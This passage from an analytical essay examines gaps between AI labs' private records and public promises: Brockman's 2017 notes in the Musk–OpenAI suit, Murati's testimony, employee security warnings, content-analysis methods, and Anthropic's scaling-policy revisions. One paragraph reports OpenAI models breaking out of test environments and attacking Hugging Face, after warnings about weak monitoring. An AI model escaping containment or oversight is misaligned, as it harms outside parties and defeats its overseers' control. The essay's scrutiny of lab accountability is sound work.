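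A promise can be sincere even if it is also meant to attract recruits, and there is evidence that the founders were willing to admit publicly that openness might end. In March 2016 a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that this seemed best in the short term but might not be in the longer term, for example if a technology was dangerous. The draft did not say that openness also helped with recruitment. So the founders' public and private accounts differed mostly in the reasons they gave for being open. A researcher who took a pay cut to join an open lab had an obvious interest in knowing that recruitment was one of those reasons.

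### Commercialization: Brockman's notes of November 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided that a non-profit could not raise enough money. On 21 July Brockman emailed Musk and Sutskever a three-step path: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. OpenAI published the email in December 2024. In September 2017 Musk registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the for-profit. The talks then failed because, in OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership and full control.

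On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote the notes that became the most quoted evidence in the lawsuit. Musk had withheld funding during the talks but was still co-chair at the time. His lawyers quoted fragments of the notes in a filing in January 2026. OpenAI responded with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer extracts beside the fragments. "B-corp" is the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation.

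| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer extract adds | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic (a call in September 2017) | Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a B-corp or an ordinary company | Close to a reversal |
| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | It was "not super clear how we get there" | A strong preference, without a settled plan |
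| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | A draft of what to say instead: "right now we have these concerns" | Reluctance to make a promise, more than a plan to break one |
| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | The sentence ends "just without him" and follows a prediction of "a very nasty fight" | Little changed |
| Converting without Musk would be "morally bankrupt" | The remark follows an account of a friendly meeting with Musk about fundraising | Little changed |

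Context matters most for the line about commitment. On its own, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" can sound like a plan to lie. OpenAI says that Musk, through his liaison Shivon Zilis, had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the non-profit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and signing an agreement not to poach staff. According to OpenAI, Brockman was working out why they could not honestly accept, and they never did. The next lines of the notes, where he drafts a more guarded statement, fit this explanation well.

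The line about honesty is harder to explain away. Brockman could have been imagining how Musk would tell the story after a future fight, but he wrote "correctly", which concedes that the story would be true. A bracketed ellipsis immediately after this sentence shows that OpenAI's extract leaves something out. Anyone judging the notes should ask for the missing passage. Musk's lawyers also had the notes and could have used anything worse in them, which makes it less likely that the missing passage is much more damaging.

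OpenAI also published the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out," which was not among the fragments it was answering. The company conceded that the others had privately considered removing Musk from the board, but said they decided against it because they thought it would be wrong.

The judge wrote that Altman's statements to Musk in late 2017 and early 2018 included assurances that he "remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure", that Altman had committed to it again in conversation with Zilis, and that Brockman had done the same. OpenAI answers that the founders had shared their preference for a for-profit with Musk and his staff, and that nobody falsely told Musk they had accepted his terms. In May 2026 Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

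These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI denies accepting particular terms, but a person can refuse those terms and still give warm assurances. Brockman denies making a commitment to Musk, whereas the judge was describing what Brockman had said to Zilis. Whether Musk was misled depends on what Zilis told him and how much he already knew, and the notes don't establish either.

The dispute over Musk has also drawn attention away from people who knew far less than he did. Musk was an insider, and the assurances others at OpenAI gave him were private. OpenAI's public commitment was to be a non-profit free of any need for financial returns. In December 2024, OpenAI published a release to prove that Musk had wanted a for-profit too. By that account, its leaders agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit should come next, but they did not announce one until March 2019, so the release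 is strong evidence of drift. OpenAI's non-profit raised more than $90 million from donors other than Musk, and an investigator would want to know which of them gave during those twenty months and what OpenAI told them.

In the September 2017 call, Musk insisted that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and Brockman agreed. They were discussing how the change would look to outsiders. OpenAI included this exchange in its own post but didn't comment on it, and instead cited the call as evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit.

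### What the court decided

In January 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial when there is no factual dispute for a trial to resolve. She refused, so Musk's claims of fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust could go to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

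Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At this stage a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, so she decided only that a jury could reasonably read the notes that way. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, went further, telling Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). An investigator who cites the order should keep the words "could be read".

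Halfway through the three-week trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed that neither side had produced conclusive evidence, and the judge remarked that the case would depend on whom the jurors believed. Instead, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late, and they never got past the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

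Musk filed the suit on 5 August 2024, and a claim for breach of charitable trust must be filed within three years. OpenAI argued that any harm occurred before 5 August 2021. The cut-off dates for the other two counts were 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, according to The American Bazaar. A plaintiff can lose for suing too late whether or not anyone deceived him.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive and said it showed that Musk had sat on his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt has a point, because the timing was a disputed question of fact, and Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. But the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time, and no jury or judge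 has decided whether OpenAI's leaders deceived him.

Musk wrote that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Some headlines said he had already appealed, but by early December 2026 there was no report of a filing or a ruling.

### Safety: Murati's testimony

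The trial also produced evidence about OpenAI's safety reviews. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and briefly its interim chief executive when the board removed Altman in November 2023. In a deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati answered no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

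Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, whose version did not match it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). She therefore knew first-hand that the two men gave different accounts, but she inferred that Altman knew his was false. He could have misunderstood the lawyers or spoken to a different one. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always".

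Under cross-examination, Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is a general answer to a specific charge. Kwon's recollection would be better evidence, and a message from the time would be better still. Murati has a competing interest because she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, but she testified under penalty of perjury, and Kwon could contradict her account of the conversation.

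Even if Murati's testimony is accurate, it does not by itself show a gap between a public commitment and private reasoning, because the safety board was an internal arrangement. To establish one, an investigator would have to date the conversation and find out what OpenAI was then telling outsiders about its reviews. The news digest TokenFeed, a weak source, reports that Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway. If that is correct, OpenAI followed its procedure, and the testimony is about one executive's willingness to avoid it.

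### Safety: the employees' warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the emails, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries its report. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said no extra security measures followed.

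The exchange is evidence of the lab's private reasoning because the executives gave a decision and a reason for it in their reply. It also matters which executives replied. Employees said that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

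OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a machine-written summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The response does not dispute that the emails exist. Without the full thread, outsiders cannot tell whether the executives dismissed the concern or thought the existing monitoring was good enough and said so in another message. The attack shows that the employees were right to worry about containment, but it happened later, so what the executives learned in July is a poor basis for judging their sincerity.

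Five people told Reuters for a November report that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and had taken them to top executives and the board. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the report, describes one complaint that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff who raised concerns came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

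That belief is the employees' interpretation of their managers, so it is weaker evidence than a manager's own words. Because the sources are anonymous, the two in the first report may also be among the five in the second, so we can't assume there are seven witnesses.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain its model weights. The last detail matters for the register because companies had promised the White House that they would protect weights, and by OpenAI's account the loose access to code did not break that promise. The company changed course in August 2026, when an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers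 to security work, according to one of the sources. The move supports the view that security had been understaffed, and it also shows that the leadership acted on the problem after the attack and before either report appeared.

### Rules for reading private documents

An investigator should put each document on one timeline with the public statements and the conduct. Someone who had only Sutskever's email would conclude that OpenAI's founders began to doubt openness three weeks after promising it. The June and November emails show that they were planning exceptions before the announcement. Dates also help the accused. Brockman worried that it would be a lie to promise a non-profit and become a B-corp "three months later". OpenAI set up its for-profit sixteen months later, a year after Musk left.

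A quoted line should be read within its whole thread, including what came before and after it and who replied. Ellipses and square brackets are the first places to check, because they mark where text was cut or changed. Silence should not count as agreement. Sutskever's email went to Altman and Brockman as well as Musk, but the published thread contains only Musk's reply. When two hostile sides have each published a selection, whatever appears in both is fairly safe to rely on.

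People use private notes to try out thoughts that they later reject, so a musing is weaker evidence than a decision. A decision is usually sent to someone who can carry it out, often includes a date or a sum, and has consequences that an outsider can check. Brockman's three-step email of July 2017 had dates and went to the people who could act on it, and within two months Musk had registered a company. Brockman sent nobody his note about wanting Musk out, and the board never removed Musk. Although the note is more exciting to read, the email deserves much more weight.

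One person's message doesn't necessarily show what the organization thought. It is stronger evidence about a lab when its author had authority over the subject and colleagues acted on it. Brockman and Sutskever wanted the B-corp in November 2017, but the same notes record Altman describing his views as weakly held and offering to go along with whatever kept the two of them happy. "OpenAI wanted a for-profit" is a fair summary of where this led, but as a description of that week it gives Altman a firmer view than the notes do.

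*Exposure will change what people write.* Brockman's notes are candid because he did not expect a jury to read them. Every executive in the industry now knows that a jury might. Some will move awkward discussions to phone calls, and others will write emails meant to look good in court. If a lab's recent messages contain no doubts, the lab may have become more sincere or only more careful, and the messages alone will not show which. Comparisons between labs need the same caution, since OpenAI's record is so full largely because a co-founder sued it. For recent years, an investigator should rely more on records that a lab needs to operate and that are hard to write for show, such as budgets, staffing plans, access logs and calendars showing who met whom before a decision.

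## Comparing internal and public documents systematically

Reading a message in its full context shows what its writer meant, but not how typical the message was. In *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI collected inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies and their leaders. The collection can't show how often companies contradict themselves, because the group was looking for inconsistencies and nobody knows how many consistent statements it left out. Every entry may still be accurate, and an investigator can use the collection to find leads.

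Researchers use content analysis to measure how often something appears in a set of documents. The researcher defines the set in advance and takes either all of the documents or a random sample. A written coding scheme lists the possible labels and explains which wording gets which label. At least two coders label the same documents independently, and the researcher measures how closely they agree. The researcher then compares how common each label is in texts written for different audiences. Anyone who doubts the result can check it by applying the scheme to the same documents.

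### The ExxonMobil study

The best-developed example concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s. The company accused the journalists of cherry-picking statements, posted many of the documents itself, and invited the public to read them all. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

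The two researchers collected 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like editorials) from *The New York Times*. ExxonMobil had released 22 of the 32 internal documents, so its critics did not choose them all. The researchers labelled each relevant passage according to whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans, then gave each document an overall label. One researcher coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall label for 89% of them.

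| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed doubt, alone or mixed with acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 8 (17%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 12 (34%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 (88%) |

These percentages leave out documents that took no position. Half of all 32 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, compared with 80% of those that took a position.

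The 80% also depends on a rule about reasonable doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans caused it up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in those years. Without this rule, only 3 of the 18 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 11 did both and 4 expressed only doubt. Still, 14 of the 18 acknowledged it at least partly, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials.

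A bigger weakness is that the comparison mixes a difference in audience with a difference in date, because all but two of the internal documents are from before the 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The peer-reviewed papers cover the same years as the advertorials and still contradict them, but those papers were public, even if few people read them. The study is therefore strongest as evidence that the company told scientists and newspaper readers different things, and weaker as evidence of what its managers privately thought in the 1990s.

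### Comparing forecasts with what happened

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the company's temperature projections rather than its language. They found 16 projections in 12 documents that company scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that those scientists had built or run, usually with academic collaborators.

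Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the temperatures later measured, depending on the measure and on whether several scenarios in one graph count separately. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The company's own models averaged 72% to 75%, while the scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% for temperature change over time. Yet in 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

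This method doesn't require anyone to judge the tone of a sentence. However, an accurate forecast doesn't prove that its authors, let alone their managers, were confident in it at the time. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to compare its internal forecasts of when a model would reach a dangerous ability with later test results, and with what the lab was telling the public when it made the forecasts.

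### The company's objections

ExxonMobil called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said its statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science. It also pointed to sentences in two advertorials that it thought undercut the findings. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Oreskes and Supran, 2017) replied that both advertorials were already in the study's sample. One advantage of defining the set of documents in advance is that the results already include such counterexamples.

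In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published more serious objections in the journal that had carried the study. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he wrote that the researchers had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had picked the ones they examined. (The outlet published many of the internal documents, so it has a stake in the dispute.) Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change.

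Supran and Oreskes also enlarged the sample for an addendum published the same year, searching newspaper archives and screening 1,448 advertisements. In the larger sample, 72% of the advertisements from 1989 to 2004 (28 of 39) expressed only doubt, down from 81% in the original sample, and 21% acknowledged human-caused warming, up from 12%. Across all years, doubt accounted for 51% (31 of 61). The contrast between internal and public documents was real, but the original sample had exaggerated it somewhat.

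Swarup also objected that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Mobil's advertisements and Exxon's memos cannot together show that either company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes replied that they had attributed each advertorial to the right company, and that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both. That may establish who should answer for the advertisements, but it doesn't show what Mobil knew. A 1983 Mobil report is better evidence of that. It described the risk of warming and warned that restrictions on fossil fuels might follow, while noting considerable scientific uncertainty. The advertorials from after the merger avoid the problem, since one company was then responsible for both the advertisements and the research.

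ExxonMobil had also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor, to review the study for a court case. She objected that the coders knew what the study was meant to test and had already made up their minds, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. In 2015 Oreskes had tweeted that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. The 2020 reply points out that the company paid for the review and that no peer-reviewed journal published it. Both are good reasons to treat the review with caution, but neither answers her objection. Two coders with the same opinion can agree on nearly every label because they share a bias. Using outside coders who see the passages without names, dates or sources would reduce this risk. Neuendorf was also right that content analysis cannot measure how statements affected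 the public.

### A worked example for an AI lab

Suppose a regulator suspects that Larkfield, the invented lab, publicly describes its safety rules as binding but privately describes them as revisable. The regulator could classify each statement about a safety rule as "binding" if it says that Larkfield will follow the rule, or "revisable" if it says that Larkfield may change, waive or reinterpret the rule. The regulator also has to decide in advance how to classify awkward cases, such as a rule with an escape clause, which might count as revisable.

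Two coders with no stake in the result label 100 statements, 60 from public texts and 40 from internal ones, with all identifying details removed.

| | Coder B: binding | Coder B: revisable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: binding | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Coder A: revisable | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

They agree on 90 statements. But two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

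κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder kept the same totals but assigned labels at random, both would choose "binding" for 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% of statements and "revisable" for 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 51.6%, and κ = (0.90 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually accept values above 0.67, according to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026).

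The same 90% agreement can come with a much lower kappa. If coder A had called 95 statements binding and coder B 93, chance agreement would be 88.7% and kappa only 0.12. The coders would agree mainly because both called nearly everything binding, and they would agree on only one revisable statement. Similarly, in *Same question, different history* (2026), two coders agreed on 97% of items but had a kappa of only 0.60, because one label applied to about 5% of the items. A study should therefore report the full table as well as the percentage. The ExxonMobil researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also corrects for chance, and got 0.85 for their overall labels.

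The two coders then discuss their ten disagreements and settle on final labels. Suppose 45 of the 60 public statements are binding (75%), compared with 14 of the 40 internal ones (35%). The difference is 40 percentage points, and its 95% error margin is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.18

So the true difference probably lies between 22 and 58 points. To check how much the disputed labels matter, the regulator can settle all ten in Larkfield's favour. If this changed four public statements from binding to revisable and three internal ones from revisable to binding, the difference would shrink to 26 points, with a margin of 19, and would still be above zero even at the low end of that margin.

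The formula assumes that the statements are independent, but statements from the same document tend to resemble each other, so a sample drawn from a few documents gives a less precise estimate than one of the same size drawn from many. Suppose the 100 statements came from ten documents, ten from each, with a moderate correlation of 0.3 between statements in the same document. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the original margin would grow from 18 points to about 35.

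### Comparisons of AI companies so far

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI companies, mostly by comparing one kind of public text with another. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the study closest to the Larkfield example, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of labs' safety frameworks. Its coding scheme ranks obligations from "must" down to "may", so it can register a promise that has become weaker without disappearing. Zhu then checked whether each lab's own account of the revision mentioned the change. The accounts missed 64% of the important changes under a strict test, but 30% under a lenient test that gave credit for naming the commitment, or its general type, without saying how it had changed.

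Lobbying records can be hard to compare with public statements. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) linked the positions of American companies in general on nine issues to their lobbying, but the figures it used, spending and the number of lobbyists, don't show which side a company was on. Searching the filings by topic is also unreliable. In *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier searched for lobbying on federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state AI laws, and found that nearly all the matching filings were irrelevant, with many coming from financial institutions.

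Letters and consultation responses are more useful because companies state their positions in them. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) lists positions bill by bill, including OpenAI's support for preemption and Anthropic's opposition to it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American regulations. It examines the evidence commenters cited, but researchers could also code the AI companies' comments and compare them with their blog posts.

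Counting words is quicker than coding statements but easier to get wrong. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found a surge in the word "policy" on OpenAI's website and in its papers in 2017 and 2018, but the surge had little to do with governance. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions.

### Language models as coders

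Language models can code thousands of documents cheaply and very consistently. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model rate how much concern about AI was expressed in responses to a European Commission consultation. Five runs gave almost identical ratings (reliability above 0.99 out of 1). But 348 of the respondents had also rated their own concern in a survey, and the model's ratings for safety had almost no correlation with theirs (0.03).

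Part of the explanation is that the model was asked whether a text discussed safety risks, while survey respondents were asked how concerned they were. Repeated runs can agree even when the model is answering the wrong question, so an investigator should compare the model's labels with those of human coders on a sample of the actual documents.

The mismatch also differed by group. Business associations expressed more concern in their written responses than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat this as proof of strategic intent. The survey is also a poor proxy for private reasoning, since its answers went to the Commission too.

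Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding. Three repeat runs produced similar labels, with an alpha of at least 0.86 on the main ones, and Zhu rechecked 244 of the 710 commitments by hand, but no other person coded the commitments independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also had more versions of its framework in the collection than any other lab. A comparison between labs would be safer with additional human coders and a model from a developer outside the study.

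### What carries over to AI labs

A coding scheme works as well for safety rules as for climate science, but a fair sample of internal documents is hard to get. The OpenAI emails, for example, are public because litigants and the company chose to release them, and a margin of error doesn't account for the effect of that choice.

The whole 40-point difference between Larkfield's public and internal statements might come from how lawyers suing the lab chose the internal ones. Suppose 75% of Larkfield's internal statements are binding, the same share as in public. If the lawyers were about 5.6 times as likely to pick a revisable statement as a binding one, only 35% of the statements they picked would be binding. Lawyers looking for damaging evidence could easily be that selective. A regulator or auditor with access to the full archive can avoid this bias by drawing messages at random, for instance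 from everything that mentions the safety framework in the three months before a release. An outsider without such access can still compare what a lab tells legislators, customers and researchers, but should describe the result as a difference between audiences.

AI labs also change their positions much faster than oil companies. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored texts by prominent AI executives on how strongly they promoted technology as the answer to society's problems, and found that Sam Altman's score rose from moderate to extreme within a year. It cautions that audience and occasion can produce such a shift without any change in belief. A private email from March and a blog post from October may contradict each other and both be sincere, so the internal and public documents should come from the same few months.

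Short time windows contain few documents, however. If Larkfield's 40 internal statements were spread evenly over two years, each quarter would have five, and a percentage based on five statements has an error margin of around 40 points. An investigator will learn more from reading those five in order, alongside the lab's public statements from the same month, than from calculating a rate.

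## Telling an honest change of policy from a concealed one

A timeline of internal and public statements can show that a lab's leaders changed their minds. That is often sensible, since nobody writing safety rules in 2023 could have known what AI models would be like in 2026. The investigator wants to know whether the lab told outsiders about the change and gave them its real reasons. A lab that did both may still not have been entitled to make the change, and people who relied on the original promise may have a fair complaint.

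### Four tests

- *Timing.* Did the lab announce the change before the old rule would have made it do something costly? A lab that has learned something can say so at any time, while a lab that wants to escape a rule has no reason to act until the rule is about to apply.
- *Matching reasons.* Do internal records from before the announcement give the same reasons as the announcement? If executives wrote to each other about losing customers and then told the public about immature science, the stated rationale is at best incomplete.
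- *New information.* Did the lab already know these reasons when it made the promise? If it did, they can't explain a change of mind unless something made them more important.
- *Notice.* Had the lab told the people who relied on the promise that it could change? A sentence in the policy counts for less if employees were telling people the opposite.

Suppose Larkfield explains in its third year that it stopped publishing because openness had become too dangerous. The founders' email about having something worth copying gives a different reason, so Larkfield fails the test of matching reasons. The email is also older than the promise, so Larkfield fails the test of new information too. Real cases are seldom this clear. Anthropic's RSP, for example, gives a mixed result.

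### The RSP from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built the RSP on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

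In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the sentence from the policy's first version that later caused the most trouble. It committed Anthropic to pause scaling (building more powerful models) or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Writing on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund found only a narrow exception in that version, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe.

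The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider escape clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Yet the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

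Anthropic also loosened smaller rules in these years. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to give the safety margin its policy called for. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. This resembles Brunsson's legitimation, but Anthropic published the lapses itself on the same day as the looser rules, so there was no concealment.

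A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 excluded all other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month, so it narrowed the standard just as it first had to meet it. It recorded the change and argued that criminals were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. That reason may well be right. An investigator would still want to know when somebody at Anthropic first thought of it, and whether the security team had already reported that it could not meet the old standard.

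### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own. It gave three reasons:

- *Ambiguous tests.* Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
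- *Politics.* Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- *Safeguards beyond one company's reach.* Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

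Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models, including some it uses only internally. The company must get an outside review if a report covers a sufficiently powerful model and leaves out important information.

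Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model powerful enough to transform research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation applies. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

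### Revisions since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The April revision made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. The May revision mainly redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Version 3.4 made more important changes. Fully unredacted Risk Reports previously had to go to all staff with regular clearance. They now have to go to at least 200 employees, and the others still receive a lightly redacted version. Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for automated research. One way to reach that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wanted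 to capture the point when AI starts rapidly improving itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on these changes.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, reviewed part of that report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR says the review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

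According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Still, Anthropic narrowed its definition only a week before the date in dispute. Someone with access to the private figures could test whether the change mattered by applying the May and July wordings to the same data.

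On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus is public and false statements in it are illegal, so Anthropic did disclose the decision, but in a place where investors were more likely to see it than employees, researchers or regulators. The policy's plans for this point include logging all critical AI development and doing ambitious security research, but they call for a pause only if one of the situations in the appendix applies. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027 and should show how Anthropic has interpreted its rule.

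### When the old rule would have applied

Version 3.0 came well before the November decision, but when Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. The old policy's lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

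By Anthropic's own judgement, it changed the rule before the rule applied. But Anthropic was the only judge, and a lab that faces heavy obligations for crossing a line has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. In the company's favour, it published a risk report on Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

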